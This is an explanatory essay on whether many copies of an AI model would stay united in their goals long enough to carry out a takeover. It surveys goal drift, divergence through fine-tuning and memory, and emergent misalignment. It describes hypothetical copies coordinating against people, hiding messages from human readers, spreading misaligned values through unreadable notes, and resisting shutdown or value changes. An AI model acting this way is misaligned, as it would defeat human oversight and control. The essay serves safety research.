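# Goal drift among AI copies and the time an AI takeover would take

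## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A company that has trained a large AI model can run many copies of it at once. Suppose it starts 100,000 copies on the same day, all with the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input). Some copies write software, others negotiate contracts or plan laboratory work, and each keeps learning from its work. If AI systems get a chance to take control away from people a year later, will the 100,000 copies still act together?

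Many arguments about the danger of AI assume that copies of an AI would keep the same goals. A takeover here means that AI systems gain control that people can no longer reverse. A single copy with roughly human skills seems unlikely to manage that alone, but hundreds of thousands working for the same end might. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes 200,000 copies of a fictional model called Agent-3 working as a kind of company inside the AI company. They do AI research on their own and manage much of the security and networking software in their own data centres. If those copies came to want different things, their number would be a poor guide to the danger, and people might find allies among them. But if their goals take years to diverge, conflict among the copies may come too late to protect people from a takeover.

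### Why copies might act together

People who plan something risky together must find partners, learn what each wants and worry that one will inform on the rest. Copies of one model could skip much of this. They begin with the same goals, so they have little to bargain over. They reason the same way, so they will tend to reach the same plan from the same facts. Each can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. Such a group could wait for a good moment and act all at once, since no member would need to fear that a rival with different goals would act first.

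Experiments provide some support for the part about prediction. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and human subjects to answer open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some subjects earned a reward for any valid answer, some for matching another subject's answer without communicating, and some for giving a different answer. When matching was rewarded, two independent runs of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Even when matching earned nothing, all 16 models agreed with themselves substantially more often than people agreed with each other. When subjects were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. This could hamper copies that had to split up work without communicating,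 though copies that can send messages could easily avoid the problem.

Both players in these games won or lost together, so the results bear on whether copies can match each other's choices and leave open whether they would want the same outcome. Ballestero and colleagues also found the same but weaker pattern in pairs of different models. If models from separate training runs can match each other better than people do, copies of one model could probably still predict each other after a good deal of separate learning. Shared goals look like the more fragile part of the argument, because the copies must have the same goals when they act, and their common origin guarantees this only at the start.

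The worry is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, considered intelligent software that owners could copy cheaply and whose copies would then diverge. In work on brain emulations, which are software reproductions of individual human brains, Shulman argued that copies of one saved version would at first share its motives and loyalties, and that they could consent to deletion after a limited time, before different experiences changed their values. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a critical reply, quotes this routine, in which each copy works for a short period and is then replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. The routine keeps the group united only if a copy's values hold steady for at least one working period, so it already involves comparing how long values stay stable with how long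 each copy works.

### Drift and divergence

Copies can change after their common start in two main ways, fine-tuning and continual learning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. A company might fine-tune one batch of copies on contract law and another on chemistry. In continual learning, the system keeps learning while it is in use and stores the results in its weights or in a lasting memory. As Kokotajlo describes it, Agent-3 has both kinds of storage. Its developers update the weights fairly often with additional training, and the copies write records of their internal states to a large database that the other copies can read. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning changes a model's goals or mostly its skills.

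Goal drift is a change over time in what an AI system pursues, and divergence is a difference in goals between copies. The two are easy to confuse, but the argument about takeover depends on distinguishing them. For example, the company might train its model for another week on customer-service records and install the new weights in all 100,000 copies overnight. If the training happened to make the model more eager to please customers and less eager to tell them the truth, every copy would have drifted, but the copies' goals would differ from one another no more than they did the day before.

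A little notation makes the point exact. Write the goals of copy $i$ at time $t$ as

$g_i(t) = g_0 + s(t) + d_i(t)$,

where $g_0$ stands for the goals at the start, $s(t)$ for the change that all copies have undergone together, and $d_i(t)$ for the change peculiar to copy $i$. The difference between two copies is then

$g_i(t) - g_j(t) = d_i(t) - d_j(t)$.

The shared change cancels out, however large it is. This is a simplification, because goals are not really quantities that one can add and subtract, and an identical update might affect two copies differently if they had already changed. Still, it shows what an experiment needs to measure divergence, which is at least two copies with separate histories, compared with each other. Researchers who train a single model and find that its goals have changed have measured $s$ and $d$ together.

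Shared drift can still be dangerous, because it could turn 100,000 harmless copies into harmful ones in one night. But it gives no reason to expect the copies to come into conflict with each other.

Differences in behaviour are also a poor measure of divergence. A copy that drafts contracts and a copy that plans experiments behave differently because they have different instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, points out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Kokotajlo adds that a model may have what he calls an if-else compromise, pursuing one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Two unchanged copies of such a model would pursue different goals whenever their circumstances differed in the relevant way. He also suggests that a system's goals may be stable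 only in situations like those of its training, and that the way it extends them to very unfamiliar situations could be close to random. A takeover would be extremely unfamiliar, so copies that agreed in all their daily work could still disagree during one.

Two copies can also give different answers about their goals when asked, even if they haven't diverged. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. One model, trained on examples of "reward hacks" (ways of gaming a score), wrote in one answer that its ultimate goal was to take control of any system it belonged to. In another answer, the same model, with the same weights, denied having hidden goals and then described a secret protocol that sometimes put user engagement ahead of accuracy. A study that compares what two copies say about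 their goals therefore has to measure how often one copy disagrees with itself, and count only the disagreement beyond that level as divergence.

### In what sense are copies "the same"?

"The same AI" can mean several things, and once copies begin to learn separately, they can be the same in one sense but not in another. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, an online essay on AI safety, distinguishes these senses with cases such as a debate in which one model plays two debaters and a judge. All three share the same weights, but training pushes the debaters towards one kind of behaviour and the judge towards another. The table applies the main senses to the 100,000 copies.

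| Sense of "same" | When two copies have it | Bearing on shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining | Their weights descend from one original training run | A reason to expect similar goals; no later training can undo the common descent, though it may weaken the effect |
| Same weights | Every weight is identical | The closest likeness at the start; it ends with the first separate change to the weights |
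| Shared context | They work from the same text, including instructions and conversation | Goals that depend on circumstances will tend to match |
| Shared memory | They read from and write to one store of notes | Goals that develop through memory can develop together |
| Shared reward | Training scores them on a joint result | Training pushes them to succeed together |
| Same role in training | They learn from the same type of task under the same type of scoring | Similar habits; the link to goals is less certain |

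According to the essay, models with a common training history might have similar misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and so be more inclined to coordinate. Their similar internal concepts might also make it easier to agree on a signal or hide messages from human readers. Copies that are fine-tuned separately no longer have identical weights, but they still share the same pretraining. How far their goals can drift apart depends on how much of those goals came from their shared training.

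According to the essay, when an AI's weights are fixed, memory becomes the main or only place where its knowledge, plans and goals can evolve. Freezing the weights of all 100,000 copies would therefore not guarantee that they stay united if each keeps its own notes. A shared memory helps keep them united, because a lesson one copy writes down reaches the rest. But a bad lesson may spread just as well, and the copies would then again drift without diverging from one another.

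Two identical copies can have conflicting interests even when their goals are worded the same. If the goal is to keep themselves running, each copy needs a different machine to stay on, and there may be room for only one. So it matters what a copy counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that an identical deployment was running elsewhere, with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences. Fewer than 1% of responses called it "me". Hao and Ho then fine-tuned each model on 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" refers to and expressed no wishes or intentions. The share rose to 70% for versions trained to identify with their weights and 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, but was 0% for those trained to identify with one running process.

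The change also affected choices about replacement. Before the training, the models approved of their own shutdown 47% of the time when an identical deployment would take over the work, and 58% when the successor was an unrelated system. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time for the identical successor and 18% for the unrelated one. These are answers to written scenarios, and nobody knows how well they would predict behavior in a real conflict. But they count against the idea that identical weights automatically make copies treat one another as one self, and suggest that modest fine-tuning can create or remove that attitude.

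The number of agents is a separate question and matters less here. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and memory, not to the model or the hardware. On that view, the 100,000 copies are at least 100,000 entities from the first day, but they could still share a goal, as members of a movement do.

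### Two lengths of time

A takeover would probably depend on how fast AI improves. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one as little as minutes. During or after takeoff, AI systems might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that this depends on the situation, since a technology that could have given someone control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. AI systems could have this advantage without using it to take over. If 100,000 copies have the advantage only jointly, they lose it when they split.

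Divergence time is how long it takes for copies to differ too much to act together, which depends on how much disagreement they can have and still cooperate. Required duration is how long they must stay able to act together for a takeover to succeed. If divergence time is shorter than required duration, divergence hinders the takeover. If it is longer, the copies may still become unable to cooperate, but only after people have lost control.

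Both durations are measured from the common snapshot, the last version of the weights and memory that the copies shared before they began to change separately. Suppose a company installs one version everywhere on 1 January and the copies learn separately from then on. A chance for a takeover comes on 1 October, and carrying it out takes three months. The required duration is twelve months, because the copies must also have stayed united through the nine months of waiting. It makes no difference if the model first went on sale two years earlier. If the company had replaced every copy, including its memory, with a single new version on 1 September, the required duration would drop to four months. If it had replaced only the weights and let each copy keep its own notes, the reset would have been partial, removing differences in the weights but not in memory.

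One can measure these times in calendar time, in the amount of learning a copy has done (such as tasks completed or words processed), or in the number of updates to its weights or memory. Using different units for the two times can make the comparison misleading. Suppose an experiment finds that copies become too different to cooperate after 2,000 separate updates. A copy that updates itself after every task and finishes 100 tasks a day would reach that point in 20 days, while one that updates once a night would need about five and a half years. But a nightly update might draw on thousands of tasks, while an update after each task draws on only one. The same number of updates can therefore involve very different amounts of learning, and there is no reason to assume that 2,000 of each kind would change a copy's goals equally.

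Forecasts of takeoff and takeover use months and years, while experiments on drift mostly use training steps, examples or task length. Comparing them requires an estimate of how much separate learning a copy would do in a month. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the calculated divergence time will be off by about the same factor.

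## What could make copies of one model want different things?

Copies that start from one snapshot come to differ only if something changes one and not another. Four things could do this: training for a particular job, updates to the weights while the copies work, notes a copy keeps between tasks, and the text that builds up during a single long session. How much each can make the copies differ depends on how long the change lasts and how many copies share it.

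### Four ways for a copy to change

Fine-tuning happens before a copy starts its job. To prepare copies for contract law, a company collects examples of good contract work and adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble them. It can adjust all the weights, or freeze them and train a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Either way, the change persists across tasks until the company removes the adapter or installs other weights. A company would normally fine-tune one version per job, not one per copy, so copies with the same job would still be identical. With 100,000 copies split equally among ten jobs, there would be ten groups of 10,000 identical copies.

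Weight updates during use work much the same way, but the training material comes from the copies' own work. A copy finishes a task, something scores the result (a software test, say, or a customer's rating), and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. This change is also stored in the weights and lasts after the task ends. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, has updated one of its models with data from real use as often as every five hours. The copies drift together if a company pools what they have all learned and sends everyone the same new version, but they can diverge if it keeps a separate version for each customer.

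One obstacle to frequent weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already has. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan tests whether a model forgets less if it can infer its current task from the text in its context, because its updates could then be more targeted. Chan also warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. Better protection against forgetting would make it more practical to give each copy its own updates, which would give the copies' goals more opportunity to diverge.

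A copy with lasting memory files can learn while its weights stay fixed. It writes notes after a task, then looks up the relevant ones before a later task and adds them to the text it works from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes two loops in this process: an inner loop that changes what the memory holds, and an outer loop that changes the rules for managing it, based on how well the tasks went. Either loop could affect what a copy pursues. For example, the copy might write a single note that a client cares only about speed, while a rule that keeps notes about successes and discards complaints would bias everything the copy later learned.

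Notes can also change in meaning without any new experience. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising distorts a memory, because each summary loses some detail and the next one starts from what is left. A client's mild preference for short answers could become a firm rule after a few rounds. The paper proposes measuring this drift by turning the memory and an ideal, accurate record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. The same calculation could compare the memories of two copies, but only as a rough guide to divergence, since copies with different jobs keep different notes.

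A few biased memories can have a large effect on how an AI agent behaves. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often biased memories led agents to choose worse settings when they used software tools, after subtracting the errors that memories cause merely by being present. Every model tested made worse choices, and a small share of biased memories could do nearly as much damage as a memory full of them. An agent could choose worse settings without any change in its goals. Still, two copies with almost the same memories might behave quite differently if only one of them has the few biased ones.

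In a single long session, the only thing that changes is the text the model works from, which includes its instructions, the conversation and the results of its own actions. This text can shift what a copy pursues, for instance if weeks of messages about deadlines outweigh an early instruction to be careful. The change ends with the session, unless the copy has saved something to memory or the company later trains on the transcript. But a session can last as long as the task, so if a takeover took three months, the change could persist throughout, and the company's plan to delete the text afterwards wouldn't help.

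### Does training for a job change a model's goals?

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online essay that AI systems in use at the same time would probably all be aligned (have the goals that people intend) to about the same degree. He reasoned that training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so an organisation that can train one can also run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train their own, and those that did train their own would probably imitate a method that had already worked. He thought such similar systems would cooperate easily.

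Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that similar algorithms don't guarantee similar alignment. He expected AI systems to use the same algorithms but be fine-tuned on different data for different jobs, and he thought alignment depended significantly on that data. His example was GPT-3, a language model that people were then fine-tuning for many tasks.

Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough to do every job people need, a company only has to direct it to the right one, with suitable instructions or a little extra training. Hubinger called this locating the task, and he didn't expect it to change whether the system was aligned. On this view, a copy trained on contracts learns which of its skills to use but keeps whatever goal it had, rather than starting to care about contracts.

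The disagreement depends on whether a model has a goal that is separate from its skills. When Shah asked what would distinguish future systems from GPT-3 in this respect, Hubinger said roughly that they would be coherent optimisers, which pursue an objective of their own across many tasks, though he was pretty uncertain. Training could redirect such a system's skills and leave its objective unchanged. But if a model has no central goal, and its behaviour comes from many separate habits that different situations bring out, training it for a job will strengthen some of those habits and weaken others.

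Today's general models can do many jobs from instructions alone, which fits Hubinger's prediction about skills. His prediction about goals has held up less well, because in some experiments narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. Those experiments don't settle what would happen to a system with the kind of coherent objective he had in mind, because the models they used may lack one.

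Shah's other objection applies even if fine-tuning changes nothing. He pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate, and that identical systems might also fail to cooperate if they have indexical preferences (preferences about oneself, such as the wish to keep running). Hubinger agreed that AI systems would have some indexical preferences, at least where they serve users who have them, but expected copies to reach agreement about them fairly easily.

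Even unchanged copies of one model could want different things if each cares only about the reward for its own current task. Alex Mallen describes such AIs in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They are one type of "fitness-seeking" AI, which wants to do well in training and evaluation. Mallen expects that one copy would readily inform on another if that earned it a better score. The copies could still end up on the same side, because their wishes take little to satisfy and a more ambitious AI could promise them rewards for their help.

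### Would unintended goals be alike?

Shah expected most systems to be similarly aligned because people would work to make them so. That isn't reassuring about takeover, since this work has failed on any copies that want to take over. So he asked why unintended goals in particular should be uniform. Hubinger gave several reasons, some of which hold up better than others for copies that learn separately.

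His simplest reason was that copying a system copies its goals. This is true when the copies are made, except for indexical goals like those of the fitness-seekers, but it becomes less reliable as soon as the copies start learning separately. He also suggested that a misaligned system that helped to build its successor could pass on its own goals. This might preserve a goal across generations, and a successor that replaced all the copies at once would end their differences. But if the copies had already diverged, they would first have to agree on which goals to pass on.

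Hubinger also expected fine-tuning to preserve a misaligned goal, but this is the claim Shah disputes, so it can't count as independent support. Hubinger's remaining reason was that similar training tends to produce similar mistakes. He thought a system whose training went wrong would learn a simpler stand-in for the intended goal, rather than a more or less random goal, as another commenter had suggested. He expected separate training runs to mostly arrive at the same stand-in, because the training process favours some over others.

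This is a plausible reason to expect similar goals from similar training, but copies with different jobs have different training. If a copy that does legal work is rewarded for hours billed, and one that writes software is rewarded for passing tests, the simplest stand-ins are different too. Hubinger's argument relies on training reliably turning a reward into a matching goal. The more reliably it does so, the more reliably different rewards should produce different goals.

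### How goals might change on the job

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 essay series by Subramani and Arike, gives the fullest account of how an AI system's goals might change while it is in use. They begin by noting that before release, a company can choose training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behaviour. But a system that keeps learning after release could get most of its training from its work, where it is rewarded simply for doing the job well.

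The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. It doesn't claim that every job has this effect. As a remedy, it suggests giving each copy a little training in good character every day before it goes back to work. If all copies got the same training, it would also tend to make them more alike again.

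Job rewards are the clearest source of divergence in this account, because they differ from one job to another. But copies can also learn the same thing separately. Nearly every job rewards looking successful to whoever does the scoring. If all 100,000 copies learned that on their own, they would change in the same direction without communicating, and the change would belong to the shared term $s(t)$ rather than to $d_i(t)$.

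Goals might also change because a system thinks about them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. The agent has to trade simplicity off against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values it already has. A utilitarian gets clear answers in hard cases, but has to give up some of the intuitions the theory was meant to explain.

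The same starting values can be simplified in more than one way. Ngo suggests that an AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into doing what people would want under ideal conditions. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might end up wanting high reward. Suppose all the copies begin with all three values, but appearing trustworthy comes to matter more to copies that negotiate contracts and less to those that do laboratory work. The two groups could then simplify the same values differently. But Ngo also argues that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already has. Copies with the same pretraining have largely the same concepts, so they might often arrive at the same simplification.

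He also describes an opposite process, value concretisation, in which a broad value becomes narrower. An AI that wants resources might be fine-tuned in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would then earn as much reward as wanting resources, and the broader value could disappear. In a similar way, copies that start with the same goal could come to want different things if they do different jobs. Copies in finance might come to want money, and copies running data centres might come to want computing power.

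How much AI agents will reflect on their goals is disputed. An agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may prefer systems that don't question their instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that agents must often question their subgoals anyway, and that they could come to question their main goals too, for several reasons. An agent's values may conflict, as honesty and helpfulness sometimes do. It may face a situation in which nobody knows what people would want, or change its mind about a basic question, such as what consciousness is. Developers may even encourage this reflection. In the document that describes the values it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will come to endorse them after careful thought.

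Such reflection matters more when copies have lasting memory, because a copy can save its conclusions instead of losing them at the end of the session. Ngo gives a reason to think the process would be slow. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative about their values than people are, because large networks have less need to economise on complexity than human brains do. But he also thinks unfamiliar situations could trigger the process, and compares this with a politician who thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning it. Copies that had kept the same values for a year might therefore reorganise them just when a takeover became possible.

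### When values spread from one copy to another

If copies can read one another's notes or learn from one another's experience, a change in one can spread to the rest. In an earlier post, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes dislikes how its company treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note, in a form that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Over time the concern might grow strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company.

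Mallen argues that some values are better at spreading than others. A copy that wants long-term influence gains by recruiting other copies, while one that cares only about its current task has no reason to influence them. Such goals might spread even if they arose very rarely, and many of them are dangerous. He calls the risk speculative, however, and wrote that there were no clear examples of it. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, he points to one case of a character trait spreading, a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

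The same process can either divide copies or unite them. Suppose a new goal has reached a share $p$ of the copies. The chance that two copies picked at random disagree about it is

$2p(1-p)$.

When 1,000 of the 100,000 copies have the new goal, about 2% of pairs disagree. This rises to 50% when 50,000 copies have it, and falls back to about 2% at 99,000. A goal that spreads to every copy therefore divides them only for a while, and they end up as united around the new goal as they were around the old one. If the goal stops spreading halfway, they stay divided.

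How far a new goal spreads depends largely on how the company arranges the copies' memory. If all copies read from one store, a new goal could reach all of them. Mallen recommends several separate stores, some copies with no memory at all, and regular deletion. Separate stores would keep a dangerous goal from reaching every copy, but they would also let the groups that use them develop different goals. Deletion would reduce those differences by returning all copies to the same starting point.

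A critic in the discussion under *The case for countermeasures* doubts that dangerous goals would spread through a model's memories if those memories are text and the weights stay fixed. The critic argues that fixed weights keep a model close to the character its developers trained, and that it would be hard to find any text that turned today's models into schemers. If intense training hasn't made a model power-seeking, the milder selection among its notes is unlikely to do so. The critic expects careless work and cheating to spread first. Mallen replies that working on a real project differs from training because a copy in use knows that later versions of itself will continue the project, which gives it a reason to protect its aims from change. Mallen adds that an especially ambitious task could supply the first dangerous goal. The critic grants that models in use would more naturally think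 about long-term consequences, and that other kinds of memory might be worse. The critic seems to have the better case for text memories at present, mainly because Mallen's argument requires a dangerous goal to arise and then survive in a form that people can read and delete.

These mechanisms could also work in sequence. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* describes a copy that picks up a bad habit from its job, turns the habit into a long-term goal by reflecting on it, and then passes the goal to others. The first two steps make the copy's goals differ from those of the other copies, and the last step makes their goals more alike again.

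### How far can a copy move?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes unbounded updates, which allow a system to drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested before release, from bounded updates, where something limits that distance. In practice there are many degrees between the two. If the copies began to learn separately at release, the tested version is also the snapshot they all started from.

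A limit on how far each copy can move from the snapshot also limits how far copies can move from each other. Suppose one could measure the distance between two sets of goals, and no copy can get further than $B$ from the starting goals $g_0$. Then for any two copies

$\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert \le \lVert g_i - g_0 \rVert + \lVert g_j - g_0 \rVert \le 2B$.

The largest possible gap is $2B$, which occurs when two copies move as far as they can in opposite directions, and this limit doesn't grow with time. If copies could still act together when that far apart, they would never become too different to cooperate, and the divergence time would be infinite. Unbounded updates remove the limit, though the copies may still move slowly or stay close together.

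A copy with frozen weights and a small file of notes is a typical case of bounded drift. The same weights process the notes every time, the file can hold only so much text, and deleting it restores the original model exactly. Weight updates can build on one another without such a limit, because each round of training starts from the result of the last and can change how the model processes everything that follows. A company can still limit them by restricting the changes to a small adapter, or by discarding them whenever a copy's behaviour strays too far from the tested version's.

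A company can easily cap the number of words in a memory or the total change in the weights, but neither measures goals, so two copies could stay within a tight cap and still want very different things. Ngo warns that distance between weights is probably a poor guide to changes in goals, since an AI could keep most of its goals and still change which of them it pursues for their own sake. The same seems true of the length of notes, because a few entries caused most of the damage in the tool experiments.

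Subramani and Arike think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. They see more reason to use such systems for the hardest research, such as in mathematics or on cancer, where a system may have to build whole new fields of knowledge that don't fit in a file of notes. Companies might keep these systems mostly in-house and occasionally release a tested snapshot to the public. Each release would make the public copies identical again if it also replaced their memories. The copies inside the company could keep changing without limit, and whether they diverged would depend on whether their learning updated one shared set of weights or many separate ones.

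## How much drift has been measured, and over how much training or use?

Most experiments on drift compare one system with its own starting point, so they can't distinguish copies drifting apart from copies drifting in the same direction. The experiments also measure learning in different units: steps or tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) for long sessions, updates to the weights for training, and mostly rounds of work for memory.

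### Keeping a goal through a long session

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months of trading, the agent read new share prices and then bought or sold shares. It also received emails from unhappy investors, news of rivals doing better and distracting technical questions. If it started to drift from its goal, it was also shown articles that praised its new strategy. No message directly told it to change its goal.

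To measure drift, the researchers divided the shares into those that served the assigned goal and those that served the competing one. Let $\phi_b$ be the fraction of the available money that an agent put into the right shares when nobody pressured it, and $\phi_e$ the fraction under pressure. The drift score is

$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$.

An agent that invested 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Each reported score is an average over 20 runs, which differed in the random choice of messages.

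After 30 steps of pressure, agents whose goal was to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those whose goal was to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The system prompt for these agents only stated the goal. When the researchers added a few sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one, the drift almost disappeared.

In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch back once the fund had grown to a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was in the hardest version, where it kept some shares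 it should have sold. Other agents made this mistake too, and drifted more through what they failed to sell than through what they bought.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less. When they filled the history with nonsense replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. The agents apparently tended to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If this explanation is right, copies with different jobs would drift in different directions even in sessions of equal length, because each would have a different history to imitate.

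In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each step separately, so that an agent could recover from a lapse, and ran each trading test ten times. When the goal was to maximise profits and the pressure lasted 30 steps, all the newer models showed zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

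The researchers then gave each newer model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a harder version, where the transcript included a 32-step phase with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps.

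Some of this drift may be confusion about the instructions. Many of the agents that failed the harder version invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares, and in a separate test a more explicit system prompt largely stopped GPT-5-mini from drifting. The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital queue. When models took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had worked under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably.

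A model can also keep pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. Copies that take over one another's unfinished work could therefore pass on drift through the transcript alone. This would make the copies more alike if they all read the same transcript and less alike if they read different ones.

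These sessions are short compared with real work. Arike and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that tasks that take human experts an hour could already require a model to produce millions of tokens. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps the character of a helpful programming assistant, uses a recorded coding session with 9,643 agent steps. A trading step contains several actions, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but 64 trading steps are still a small part of what a copy might do in a month.

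### Prompted goals and trained values

Both trading experiments measure how well a model sticks to a goal in its prompt. Nobody had trained these models to care about a fund's profits or emissions in particular. An agent that abandons such a goal may have the same trained values as before, and those values may even be why it gave way. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an emailed claim that higher returns would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand for profit.

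If one copy hears mostly from worried pensioners and another mostly from worried environmentalists, their investments could move in opposite directions while both copies still care about being helpful to the people who write to them. A drift score would record a large change in each copy, and comparing their investments would make them look divided, even though their trained values had not diverged.

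Steady behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A model that follows its system prompt perfectly might follow any other prompt equally well, even after fine-tuning has changed what it does when the prompt leaves it a choice. Even among prompted goals, success on one test is weak evidence of success on another. When Menon and colleagues made the user's message directly contradict the system prompt, Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt, yet it was among the models most prone to picking up drift from a transcript. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, though they had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt itself changed.

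Copies that tried to take over would probably be acting on goals that no developer had put in a prompt, so their trained values matter more for this argument. Those values could be more stable than prompted goals. Arike and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to, and recommend testing whether their own results also hold for goals acquired in training. Until someone runs that test, neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steadiness over 90,000 tokens nor GPT-4o mini's failure after 16 steps can be used to estimate how long a model's trained values would last.

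### How much fine-tuning does it take?

Fine-tuning experiments come closer to the question, because they change the weights. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that these models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

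Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Fine-tuning for an honest job might therefore not change a copy's broader behaviour. The danger is greater if the job examples include cheating or carelessness, which a company might not notice in a large collection of real work.

The change to the weights can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced the effect in three families of models: Qwen, Llama and Gemma. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest kind, was enough. It changes a table of weights $W$ to

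$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$,

where $a$ and $b$ are single lists of numbers. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Two copies could share almost all their trained numbers and still behave very differently, which supports Ngo's warning that distance between weights is a poor guide to goals.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on undesired behaviour in one task in one domain of an artificial world with 8 domains and 12 tasks. After eight training steps on an easy task, each step being one update to the weights based on a batch of examples, the behaviour appeared in 15–18% of answers in other domains, or between a quarter and a third of its rate in the training domain. This spread barely depended on how common the behaviour had been in the model's original training,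 though it did depend on that for a harder task. Eight steps is very little training, but nobody knows how the result would translate to a large language model, which has far more to learn and much more existing behaviour to overwrite.

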